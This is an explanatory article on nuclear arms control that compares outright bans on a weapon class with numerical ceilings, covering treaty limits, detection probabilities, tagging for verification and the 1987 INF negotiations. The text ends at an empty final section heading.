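# Banning a Whole Class of Weapons Compared with Capping Its Numbers

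## Two ways to limit a weapon

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they hold, build or test. From 1972 until 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their nuclear missiles and bombers through a series of agreements that used two designs. A class ban, which specialists also call a zero, allows none of a defined category of weapon, while a numerical ceiling allows up to a stated number. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was a class ban on medium-range ground-launched missiles. The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in the 1970s, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) that followed, mainly set ceilings on longer-range weapons.

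A ban sets the limit at zero, while a ceiling can be above or below the number of weapons a state already owns. SALT I's ceiling on submarine missiles was above existing levels. According to the official American account, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, the United States could go from 656 launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, as long as each side gave up older launchers in exchange. START I's ceiling, set in 1991, was below existing levels and forced cuts in three steps over seven years. NTI's *INF Treaty*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, describes INF as the first treaty to reduce nuclear arms instead of creating a ceiling. INF was the first to reduce them, but START I later did so with a ceiling.

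A ballistic missile burns its engines early and then coasts along an arc, while a cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land and has a range above 5,500 km, which SALT II's negotiators took as the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers make up the "strategic" forces. A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that fires the missile, and a warhead is the explosive part. Many missiles carry several warheads that can each strike a different target, called MIRVs. The INF Treaty's range band stops at 5,500 km, where the ICBM category begins, so no ground-launched ballistic missile fell between the two.

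The table gives the limits in five agreements. SALT I froze land-based silos at the number each side already had, and its figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The other rows follow the treaty texts in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* for SALT II, the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) for INF, and NTI's *START I Treaty* and *New START Treaty* for the last two.

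| Agreement | What it limited | Level | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | ICBM silos; SLBM launch tubes; modern missile submarines | United States: 1,054 silos, 710 tubes, 44 submarines. Soviet Union: 1,618 silos, 950 tubes, 62 submarines | Interim, until a fuller treaty |
| SALT II (1979) | ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers, and long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft | 2,400 for each side, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. Within that: 1,320 for MIRV launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles; 1,200 for MIRV launchers alone; 820 for MIRV launchers on land | To the end of 1985; never ratified |
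| INF (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and their launchers | 0 | Unlimited; ended August 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers; the warheads attributed to them | 1,600 missiles and bombers, of which 154 heavy ICBMs; 6,000 warheads, of which 4,900 on ballistic missiles | 1994 to 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Deployed missiles and bombers; their warheads; all launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 700; 1,550; 800 | 2011 to February 2026 |

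### What every limit has to settle

Whether a treaty permits zero weapons or 1,600, negotiators have to agree on which weapons count, where the rule applies, how long it lasts and which activities it covers.

Counting weapons under a cap is difficult. SALT I counted launchers, so a missile with several warheads counted the same as a missile with one. SALT II also counted launchers, but added lower limits for launchers of any type that a side had developed and tested for MIRV missiles, regardless of what a particular silo held. START I counted warheads, but partly by convention, with an agreed number for each missile type. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let the United States equip each one for up to twenty. Those 150 bombers could therefore carry 3,000 cruise missiles but count as only 1,500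 warheads. Similarly, 180 Soviet bombers counted as eight warheads each but could be equipped for up to sixteen.

New START changed the counting rules again. Its parties counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the 1,550 limit 74 percent below START I's 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the two totals come from different counting rules, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how many weapons were cut.

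A total ban eventually removes the need for most of this bookkeeping. Once the banned missiles are gone, the parties no longer need to agree on how many warheads each one carries. INF's parties needed agreed warhead numbers only while they were still destroying the missiles. A ban does need a precise boundary for the class, and INF set one with a defining threshold, a number that determines whether an item belongs to the banned category. Its lower threshold was a range of 500 km.

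The INF talks at first dealt only with missiles in Europe, but the resulting ban covered the whole world. Treaties that set ceilings also have rules about location, and these are more detailed. START I required each side to keep its storage and repair sites for a given type of ICBM at least 100 km from the silo bases for that type, which made bringing up spare missiles slower and easier to notice. New START barred its parties from basing strategic weapons outside their own territory.

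The ceilings in the table had end dates or, in SALT I's case, were a stopgap. New START was to run for ten years, with an extension of at most five. INF, which was a ban, had unlimited duration. This difference makes sense because a figure such as 2,250 launchers suits a particular balance of forces, and the parties will want to revisit it when the balance shifts, whereas a ban needs no updating unless a party wants the weapon back. The difference mattered less in practice, because SALT II, INF and New START all let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". INF and SALT II required six months' notice, and New START three. INF lasted thirty-one years and START I fifteen. Neither side ratified SALT II, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both honoured its terms until 1986, a year past its intended expiry.

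The main practical difference between a cap and a ban is in the activities each allows. Under a cap, factories stay open because a state may replace and modernise the weapons it keeps. SALT II, START I and New START all contain that right in nearly the same words. The factories also produce spares, which need their own limits. START I allowed each side 250 non-deployed missiles for its mobile launchers, 60 training launchers, 45 test launchers (40 after the first seven years) and 20 newly retired missiles on static display. Each of these limits needs its own definitions and can cause its own disputes. Under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, the parties had to stop production and flight tests on the day the treaty took effect, three years before the last missile had to be eliminated, and they could not keep the missiles at training facilities in the meantime.

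### The terms of the INF Treaty

The INF treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, together with the launchers and listed support equipment, and banned them from ever possessing, producing or flight-testing such missiles again. A clarification in the spring of 1988 confirmed that the ban covered nuclear, conventional and "exotic" warheads alike. The main weapons affected were the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe, and the American Pershing II ballistic missile and ground-launched cruise missile, which the North Atlantic alliance had decided to deploy in response. The two sides had eighteen months to eliminate missiles with ranges up to 1,000 km and three years to eliminate the rest, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles in all.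 Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft remained legal. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

### Watching, visiting and breaking out

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors used to check whether the other side is complying. In SALT II, INF and New START, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them.

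On-site inspection is a visit by the other side's inspectors to a place where controlled items are or might be. Gottemoeller (2007) recalls in *Looking Back* that INF was the first treaty in American history to allow American inspections on Soviet soil and Soviet inspections on American soil. She also claims that INF was easier to verify because it was a total global ban.

Breakout is a fast return to a forbidden weapon or number after leaving or breaking an agreement. Some of SALT II's minor clauses make most sense as precautions against it. For instance, neither side could store more ICBMs near its silos than normal operations required, or develop systems for reloading silos quickly.

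### Most treaties mix the two

Most of these agreements combine caps with bans. SALT II was mainly a ceiling, but its Article IX banned longer-range ballistic missiles on surface ships, missile launchers on the seabed, nuclear weapons in orbit, and mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs. START I had a longer list of such bans. START II, which the two countries signed in 1993 but which never came into force, would have gone further. Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* gives the overall ceiling for its first phase as between 3,800 and 4,250 warheads for each side. In a second phase the ceiling was to fall to between 3,000 and 3,500, and by the end of that phase both sides were to give up every land-based missile with more than one warhead. Submarine-based missiles could still have carried several warheads each.

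The INF Treaty also combined the two designs, using a cap as a temporary step toward a ban. Twenty-nine months after the treaty entered into force, each side was limited to deployed intermediate-range missiles carrying no more than 180 warheads, and to a total stock of such missiles carrying no more than 200. Seven months later, both limits fell to zero.

One treaty may cap a type of weapon that another bans. SALT II counted long-range ballistic missiles launched from aircraft against ground targets toward its limit of 2,400, and START I banned them. The treatment of land-based missiles on mobile launchers changed in the opposite direction. During SALT I the United States wanted to ban them because they were so hard to verify, and when it could not get agreement, it formally stated that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. A protocol to SALT II temporarily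 banned their deployment. START I then allowed them, with a limit of 1,100 warheads. By then the two governments had been inspecting each other's missile sites under INF for several years, which probably made a ceiling on mobile missiles easier to accept, though changes in what each side wanted to build must have mattered too.

The two rules are best compared for a particular weapon at a particular time, by asking several questions. If one side cheats, what will the other side see, and will that be enough to prove it? Who decides whether a given missile belongs to the banned class? What do the parties have to destroy, and how quickly could one of them rebuild it? How much cheating could go unnoticed, and would that much matter in a war? Where do the money and the engineers go once a weapon is banned? If a state breaks the rule, does having a clear rule make it easier to bring that state back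 into compliance? Governments and researchers face a similar choice over artificial intelligence, where some would ban certain capabilities and others would cap the computing power that goes into a system. It is unclear how many of the answers from missiles apply there.

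## How one sighting can prove a violation

A sighting is one confirmed observation of a controlled item by a satellite, an inspector or a witness. If a treaty bans a type of Soviet missile and an American satellite photographs one on a forest road, the photograph is evidence of a violation, because the Soviet Union may not own any. If the treaty instead allows a hundred, the same photograph shows only that the Soviet Union owns at least one. To prove cheating, the United States would have to find a hundred more. The American INF negotiator Maynard Glitman later summed up this difficulty in a remark about the "101st missile".

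The argument is older than any of the treaties in the table above. Finkelstein (1962) made it in *Arms inspection*, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked over how much inspection a disarmament agreement needed. He thought total prohibitions would in most circumstances be easier to inspect than partial ones, because the inspector no longer has to separate what is permitted from what is not. A small find is clear evidence of a violation only if the whole category is illegal. But he noted that even under a total ban on missiles, the parties could quarrel over whether the ban covered components, basic research or the training of missile crews.

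By the time the INF Treaty was in force, specialists took for granted that a ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit. Fetter and Garwin (1989) open *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* by calling this "long understood" and give two reasons. A single sighting of a banned weapon proves a violation, and a ban ends the legal training, testing and repair that could hide illegal weapons.

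### A worked example

Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and one side secretly has 120. Over a year, the other side's satellites and inspectors have a 10% chance of spotting each missile. Assume the sightings are independent and nobody counts the same missile twice.

Suppose the treaty banned the missile altogether and the cheater had only the 20 illegal ones. The chance of missing each missile is 0.9, so the chance of missing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The other side therefore has about an 88% chance of spotting at least one, which is enough to prove a violation.

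Under the ceiling, the other side has to judge compliance from the number of sightings. An honest state with 100 missiles would produce an average of 10 sightings a year, and the cheater with 120 would produce 12. But an honest state would produce 12 or more by chance in about 30% of years, so a government that alleged a violation at 12 would often accuse an honest partner. To keep the risk of a false accusation at 5% or less, it would have to wait for 16 sightings, and a state with 120 missiles would produce that many in only about 14% of years.

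With the same 20 illegal missiles, the chance of detecting a violation is 88% under the ban and 14% under the ceiling. The count would have an 88% chance only if the cheater had about 205 missiles, more than twice the limit. A second year of searching raises the chance to over 98% under the ban, while ten years of pooled counts raise it to only a little over 60% under the ceiling.

Under a cap, even sixteen sightings could come from an honest state having an unlucky year, and the accused government can say so. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, treats the final judgment on compliance as political rather than technical, because some uncertainty in the data always remains. A ban leaves political leaders less to interpret, provided they agree on what a photograph shows, which can be difficult when a permitted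 missile looks like a banned one.

### When everything is visible

A ban's advantage depends on how easy the weapons are to see. The table repeats the calculation for different chances of spotting each missile, with 20 illegal missiles and the same 5% cap on false accusations in every case.

| Chance of spotting each missile | Ban: chance of at least one sighting | Ceiling: sightings needed to raise the alarm | Ceiling: chance of reaching that number |
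|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 16 | 14% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 59 | 61% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 96 | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 101 | 100% |

If the other side can see every missile, it can count all 120, and a ban is no easier to check than a cap. This was roughly true of missile silos, which is why the SALT agreements could set ceilings and rely on satellites to check them. Fetter and Garwin point out that silos, bombers and missile submarines were all hard to hide from national technical means.

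Mobile missiles and cruise missiles changed this. A mobile missile survives by moving and staying hidden, which also makes it hard for others to count. Cruise missiles are small, and the nuclear version looks almost the same as the conventional one. In the table, these weapons moved from the bottom row towards the top.

On-site inspection alone does not solve the problem. Fetter and Garwin imagine inspectors who visit three sites over a year and find thirty missiles at the first, forty at the second and fifty at the third. The counts add up to 120, but the true total might be 120 or more, or only fifty if the same missiles kept moving ahead of the inspectors. To get a reliable total, the inspectors would have to visit every site at once. That would take a great many inspectors, and it would also show a potential enemy where every missile was at the same moment, which is the information needed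 for a surprise attack.

In the late 1980s, many strategists thought mobile missiles were good for stability, because a country need not rush to fire missiles that its enemy cannot find. Fetter and Garwin therefore looked for a way to get the benefits of banning mobile missiles while leaving some in place.

### Tags

A tag is a mark that is fixed to each permitted weapon and cannot be copied or moved. If the treaty allows 100 missiles, the inspecting side makes exactly 100 tags and each legal missile gets one. Any missile without a valid tag is then illegal, however many missiles the inspectors have seen, so the ceiling becomes a ban on untagged missiles. In the worked example, the cheater's 20 extra missiles have no tags, so the chance of catching at least one goes back up to 88%, as long as the observer is close enough to check for a valid tag.

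Richard Garwin (not the Garwin who wrote with Fetter) explained the idea with cars in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (2001). Without number plates, a government that wanted to limit the number of cars would have to gather every car in the country into a few fields, count them, and check that none were left outside. With plates, a police officer can stop one car and find out whether it is legal.

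In their main calculation, Fetter and Garwin consider a cheater who puts 100 untagged mobile missiles in a deployment area. Inspectors may search a random 1% of the area at each visit, and they have a 20% chance of finding any missile in the part they search. Their chance of finding a given illegal missile in one visit is therefore 1% times 20%, or 0.2%. Four visits a year for two years make eight visits, so the chance of missing all 100 missiles on all eight is 0.998^800, or about 20%. The inspectors therefore have about an 80% chance of finding the violation within two years. This result doesn't depend on the number of legal missiles.

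The result depends on the inputs. With 20 illegal missiles instead of 100, the same eight visits give only about a 27% chance. The calculation also assumes that the cheater scatters the missiles. If all 100 sat in a single patch covering 1% of the area, the inspectors would have to pick that patch, and their chance over two years would fall to about 8%. Grouping the missiles would be risky for the cheater, because satellites could find them more easily and a few warheads could destroy them all. A more serious limitation is that the calculation applies only if the illegal missiles are somewhere the inspectors are allowed to go.

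A second calculation, from *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin 1990), shows why painted numbers are a poor substitute for tags that can't be copied. It assumes 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites and a cheater who adds 10% more, painting duplicate numbers on the extra tanks but never keeping two tanks with the same number at one site. Each week inspectors visit two sites and check a tenth of the tanks at each. They can prove cheating only by finding the same number twice, which has about a 1.4% chance of happening in a given week and about a 50% chance over a year. If the tags can't be copied, the extra tanks have no valid tags, and checking a tenth of the tanks on one visit to one site has a 98% chance of finding at least one of them.

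### What a tag has to withstand

Fetter and Garwin's 1989 chapter gives nine requirements for tags, three of which guard against cheating by the side that owns the weapons. The owner must not be able to copy a tag, make the tag reader register a tag that is not there (for instance, by relaying the signal from a genuine tag elsewhere), or move a tag from one weapon to another without leaving traces. Where the tag goes matters as much as how it is made. A tag fixed permanently to a tank's fender would be useless, because the owner could unbolt the fender and attach it to one illegal tank after another while moving them into hiding. A tag on the turret would work better, since a limit on turrets is close to a limit on tanks.

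To protect the owner, the tag must also not reveal where weapons are in real time, because that could guide an attack. Nor can it collect anything beyond what verification needs, such as signs that the weapons are badly maintained. One solution is for the inspecting side to supply twice as many tags as needed and let the owner pick half at random to take apart.

The remaining four requirements are practical. The tag must rarely raise a false alarm, not interfere with the weapon, survive heat, vibration and rough handling, and not cost too much. The cost looks manageable. Even at $15,000 a tag, it would have cost about $2 billion to mark the 142,200 tanks, guns, aircraft and other items that the Western alliance wanted to permit under a treaty on conventional forces. Governments were then spending hundreds of billions a year on those forces.

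When one sighting is enough to prove a violation, even a small error rate can lead to false accusations. Suppose the tag reader fails to recognise one genuine tag in a thousand. Inspectors who read 2,000 tags would then have about an 86% chance of wrongly finding at least one illegal weapon. Frequent false alarms would also make it easier for a real cheater to dismiss a true finding as an error, and Fetter and Garwin warned that a cheater might cause false alarms on purpose.

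Several technologies seemed able to meet the requirements. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a tag made by brushing glitter paint over a serial number. The flakes settle at random, so light from several angles produces a pattern that a camera can record but nobody can reproduce. An electronic tag could hold a list of secret numbers, give out one at each reading and then erase it, so that intercepting one number would not help anyone forge the next.

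### How far START and New START went

START I adopted part of this idea, but only for ICBMs for mobile launchers. The rules are in the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the treaty's inspection protocol. Each missile had to carry a unique production number, and its owner had to give that number to the other side. Inspectors could read the numbers during most kinds of inspection. For missiles that left the factory after the treaty was signed, the owner had to number both the first stage and the launch canister (the tube in which the missile travels) and report which numbers went together. At factories with foreign monitors at the gate, the owner also had to tell the monitors the number before the missile left.

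This was a weak tag by Fetter and Garwin's requirements. The owner applied the number with its own technology, and the annex did not require glitter, secret codes or anything else to make the number hard to copy. The protection came from an agreed list, monitors at the factory gate and regular inspections. An inspector who found a missile whose number was not on the list would have had direct evidence of a violation. If the number was a copy, the inspector would have needed to find the original too, which is the same problem as with the painted tanks.

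New START extended identifiers to more weapons but did not make them harder to forge. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber had to carry an identifier that could not be changed, but the owner still applied it using its own technology and decided its size. The owner's escort also chose where inspectors stood to read it. The treaty texts do not explain why the two governments did so little to prevent forgery. Getting a country to accept a foreign device on its nuclear missiles is difficult, however, and Fetter and Garwin themselves thought tags worthwhile only where an agreement would otherwise be impossible.

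### Later designs

Warheads are even harder to tag than missiles. They are small, they move between bases, storage sites and workshops, and their owners do not want foreign objects attached to them. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) revived the buddy tag, an idea from Sandia in the early 1990s for a tag that stays near the warhead instead of on it.

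Each side receives one buddy tag for every warhead it declares. When the other side announces an inspection, traffic in and out of the chosen site stops. The host switches on the tags there, and a motion sensor in each one begins recording. When the inspectors arrive, a light on each tag shows green if the tag has stayed in place and red if somebody has moved it. The inspectors check that the tags are genuine, then count tags and warheads. If there are more warheads than tags, the host has broken the limit. The inspectors need no information about any other site, so the method keeps the main benefit of tagging.

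The team built a prototype buddy tag from a small commercial computer and a sensitive motion sensor, with batteries that lasted more than a day. The tag must detect a move of more than a metre and ignore one of less than 75 centimetres, despite vibration from nearby machinery. The inspection procedure posed harder problems. The project did not work out how to make sure that the host does not drive extra warheads out of the site between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. Critics also repeatedly pointed out that a host could put a dummy beside each tag and keep the real warhead somewhere else. DeLand and colleagues replied that the hidden warheads would have to be kept outside the declared system, and that inspectors could measure a random sample of objects to confirm that they were warheads, although this would give up some of the privacy that buddy tags were meant to protect.

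Active tags, by contrast, stay attached to the missile, its canister or its launcher and transmit its location. Fetter and Garwin considered a version that would transmit at random, about once every ten days. If the missiles moved every day, the other side would know where only about a tenth of them were at any time. Satellite navigation has since made it cheap for a tag to find its position, and more recent proposals would use active tags to check where missiles are rather than how many exist, for instance by reporting only whether a missile is east or west of the Ural Mountains. Satellite navigation signals can be faked, however, so a tag would need a way to detect this. Active tags also can't reveal an untagged missile. To detect one, the inspecting side still has to photograph a missile and find that no tag was there at the time.

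### Legal activity as cover

A ban's other advantage is that it makes a whole range of supporting activity illegal or pointless. Finkelstein listed the steps between a decision to cheat and a usable weapon: research, design, prototypes, tests, factory tooling, production, training and deployment. Under a ceiling, most of these steps routinely go on legally. A satellite image of a missile test is weak evidence of cheating, because the owner may test the missiles it is allowed to have. Under a ban that includes testing and production, as the INF Treaty did, each step is another chance to detect cheating.

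Tagging the permitted weapons does not give a cap the full advantage of a ban. Fetter and Garwin describe an army that keeps a tagged set of tanks for everyday use and a hidden, untagged set for the start of a war. Its soldiers can train on the legal tanks and then fight in the illegal ones. A state could also hide tanks under a complete ban, but its soldiers would have no tanks to practise on. Fetter and Garwin called this difference "possibly decisive" in 1989 and "decisive" in 1990.

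Tags can still make cheating more expensive. If every factory, test range and repair depot admits only tagged missiles, the cheater has to build a second, secret set of facilities for the untagged ones. Satellites can watch missile tests fairly easily, so the cheater may never get to test its untagged missiles, which would make them less valuable. Limits on the number of trained crews would also help.

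Finkelstein saw a drawback in banning preparations. Factories and stocks of components help a cheater, but they also help the cheater's victim to catch up. If an agreement eliminates both, an honest state that discovers a violation has to start from nothing. He also expected preparations to be hard to define, and cited a recent example. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union ended an informal pause in nuclear testing, having secretly prepared for a long series of tests. President Kennedy said the following February that any new agreement should protect against such preparations. The United States then proposed no such protection, and Finkelstein supposed this was because preparations were hard to define and banning them would require more inspection. The INF Treaty handled this problem better because flight tests and missile production are fairly easy to define, whereas research and design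 would have been much harder.

### When the cheater shuts the door

The calculations so far assume that illegal weapons are as easy to find as legal ones, but a cheating state will try to make them harder to find. If the chance of spotting each hidden missile in a year is 1% instead of 10%, the chance of spotting at least one of 20 illegal missiles under a complete ban is only 18%.

Fetter and Garwin make a related point about inspections, which is the most serious objection to their own tagging proposal. The owner controls access to the site, so a state that knows an inspector is about to find an untagged missile will delay or refuse the visit, because being caught would do more damage than an excuse. Inspectors would therefore probably never see the conclusive evidence that makes tagging attractive. They would see a refusal, a convoy leaving just before they arrived, or a tampered tag.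 Worse, once everyone agrees that a missing tag proves cheating, other governments may refuse to accept any weaker evidence.

The same problem affects bans, but I think less severely for weapons that satellites can recognise.

An inspector has to get close to a missile to check its tag, but a satellite photograph may be enough to show that a banned missile exists. A country that is cheating can refuse an inspection, but it can hide the missile from satellites only by keeping it under cover, where it is of limited use to its crew.

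In the last years of New START, which capped deployed warheads, Russia's refusals to allow inspections clearly violated the inspection rules but did not show how many warheads it had deployed. According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia had failed since 2022 to allow American inspections on its territory. After announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, it also stopped sending the required notifications and data, though it still claimed to be respecting the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the American compliance report for 2024, which judged that Russia was "probably close to the deployed warhead limit" for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* had expected this kind of doubt to grow the longer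 the notifications and inspections were missing.

A ban would not have opened the bases to inspectors, so the United States might still have suspected that Russia had some banned weapons. But it would not have had to work out whether Russia's total was slightly above or below 1,550, because a single confirmed warhead of a banned type would have proved a violation.

Some sightings are also beyond the cheater's control. Fetter and Garwin mention that a train carrying secret missiles might crash, or that people inside the cheating state who are loyal to the treaty might reveal them. Garwin wanted treaties to encourage such people through what he called societal verification. Governments would publish the treaty widely, make it a crime at home to do what the treaty forbids, and give citizens the right and the duty to report violations. This works much better under a ban, or under a ceiling with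 tags, than under a plain ceiling, because a mechanic who services a banned or untagged missile knows that it is illegal, while one who services the 101st missile under a plain limit of 100 cannot tell it from the others.

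## From 100 warheads to zero in the 1987 talks

Sighting a missile is better evidence of a violation under a ban than under a cap, but negotiators still have to decide which inspections to require, and they rarely do this for both kinds of treaty. The United States did so in 1987. In March it proposed a treaty that let each side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, and in September it proposed one that allowed none. The missiles, the governments and most of the negotiators were the same, so comparing the two drafts is close to an experiment. However, other things also changed that summer, and some of them could explain why the United States ended up asking for fewer inspections.

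Much of the record comes from *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a staff history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for such talks. The agency prepared it for the Senate committee considering the treaty, and so had a reason to make the American choices look orderly.

### The Reykjavik formula

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in principle to ban intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to cap each side at 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, with the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States.

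A ceiling of 100 warheads would have meant a deep cut for the Soviet Union, which in January 1985 had at least 396 SS-20 launchers, enough for 1,188 warheads. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the ceiling would have left it 33 missiles. The American missiles carried one warhead each, so the United States could have kept 100.

The two leaders also agreed on the outline of verification. The sides would exchange data before and after the reductions, inspectors would watch the destruction of missiles, and the remaining missiles and their supporting facilities would be monitored. This monitoring was needed only because some missiles would remain.

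### What the ceiling was going to require

The United States presented its draft treaty on 4 March 1987 and the detailed verification measures eight days later, after working through objections from the allies whose bases Soviet inspectors would visit. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* described the package as probably the most sweeping in the history of arms negotiations. Each side would declare where its missiles and their support facilities were, keep them nowhere else, and update the information as it changed. Each would also broadcast the engineering measurements from its flight tests without encryption. American officials said the Soviet Union was then encrypting more than 90% of its measurements.

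Two of the proposed checks were especially intrusive. About 200 inspectors from each side would live on the other's territory, at six to fourteen sites where the missiles were built, stored, maintained or deployed. Inspectors could also demand to visit any suspect site at short notice, and the other side could not refuse. An American official accepted that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but thought they would hold back because the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's.

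The 100-warhead ceiling created the need for resident inspectors. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the negotiators could not ban production or flight tests while they assumed that each side would keep some missiles, so inspectors had to count the missiles leaving the factories.

The rule about declared locations, by contrast, would have banned missiles everywhere else. Washington wanted all the Soviet missiles at a single base near Novosibirsk in Siberia, so one SS-20 photographed west of the Urals would have proved cheating under the ceiling too. Counting would still have been a problem inside the permitted area and at the factories and depots. The ceiling the Americans actually proposed would therefore have been easier to verify than a plain limit of 100 missiles that could be anywhere.

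### The claim that zero would be simpler

American officials told the Soviets in Moscow in mid-April that giving up the last 100 warheads would simplify verification. Reagan repeated this when the final round of talks opened on 23 April, and his negotiators were still making the argument in June.

Glitman's remark about the 101st missile comes from an oral history published by ADST, the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. His team, he said there, had come up with "all kinds of technical ways" of checking a ceiling, and would have needed none of them at zero, "because if you see one, it's a violation". He expected to need fewer inspections as a result. (His number fits the American missiles. The first illegal SS-20 would have been the 34th.)

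These statements came before the United States cut its demands in August, so the argument was not invented to excuse the cut. But they were also a bargaining tool, because Reagan had wanted zero since 1981 and the promise of easier inspections gave Moscow one more reason to accept it. Soviet leaders may have doubted that the United States preferred zero. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, summarises a Politburo meeting on 16 April at which Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze complained that the Americans wanted to keep the 100 warheads and opposed a global zero. According to the American account of the same talks, the United States preferred zero but would stand by the Reykjavik formula.

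### From July to December

Gorbachev accepted zero in an interview with the Indonesian newspaper *Merdeka*, published on 22 July 1987. He also agreed to eliminate shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km, and the combination became known as "double global zero". The White House (1987) welcomed the news the same day and said the change would make verification easier.

The American demands did not shrink at once. On 5 August the national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, discussed inspections with defence reporters. The stricter options then under study included challenge inspections at two hours' notice and six teams of 100 inspectors stationed on the other side's territory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). Carlucci said the American intelligence community was divided over the short-notice plan.

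Three weeks later the United States gave Soviet negotiators a much smaller verification plan, which dropped the resident inspectors at missile plants and allowed far fewer surprise inspections. The State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* on 26 August, said that factory monitors had been meant to enforce the 100-warhead limit, and that under a ban the factory itself would have to be dismantled.

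On 14 September the Americans presented a full draft treaty that set the limit at zero, with a protocol on inspections. Reagan (1987), in *Statement on the Proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, called it a logical progression from the earlier draft and said that its checks were "tailored" to the new outcome. The draft also banned production and flight tests, but the test ban also depended on how quickly the missiles would be destroyed. Moscow still wanted five years, and over that period both sides would have needed test flights to be sure the remaining missiles worked. A total ban on testing became possible once they converged on three years.

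Factory monitoring then came back into the talks. In October the Soviets said that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked like that of the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The Votkinsk plant that had assembled the SS-20 was still assembling the SS-25, so Oakley's factory was not going to be dismantled. The final treaty allowed up to thirty American inspectors to live at Votkinsk. They could take images through every missile canister that left the plant and open eight a year to measure the stages inside. Thirty Soviet inspectors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

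American sources disagree about whose idea this was. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credits the Soviets with reviving the American proposal. But a senior official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) described hard bargaining that ended in the last minutes of talks on 24 November. Until then, the official said, the Soviets were convinced that Washington was bluffing about letting inspectors into its own plants. Both accounts could be true if Moscow offered access to Votkinsk in October and the two sides then argued about what the Soviets would get in return.

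The table compares the checks proposed for the ceiling with those in the treaty.

| Check | Ceiling of 100 warheads (American proposal, March 1987) | Ban (treaty, December 1987) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on missiles and sites, with updates | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Inspectors watch the destruction | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | Yes | Yes, including former missile sites | Kept |
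| Resident inspectors | About 200 from each side, at 6 to 14 places | Up to 30 from each side, at one plant | Dropped in August, restored in November on a smaller scale |
| Visits to any suspect site, with no refusal | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Flight-test data | Broadcast without encryption | Flight tests banned | Replaced |
| Opening SS-25 garages to satellites on request | No | Up to six times a year | Added |

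The treaty's inspections were simpler than those in the March plan, but still extensive. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the American inspection agency, the United States could send ten-person teams to 130 Soviet sites in the first 60 days, and the Soviet Union could send teams to 31 American ones. Together, the two countries could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first full year. The Stockholm Document, a 1986 agreement that let 35 countries inspect one another's large military exercises, had led to five challenge inspections in all of 1987. The United States first estimated that it would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

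Much of this effort went into verifying the reduction to zero by checking the first declarations, watching missiles burn, and confirming that bases had closed. A ceiling of 100 would have required nearly all of the same work, since the Soviet Union would still have had to destroy more than nine-tenths of its SS-20s. The ban reduced the work mostly afterwards, when there was no remaining force to monitor.

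### Did zero cause the change?

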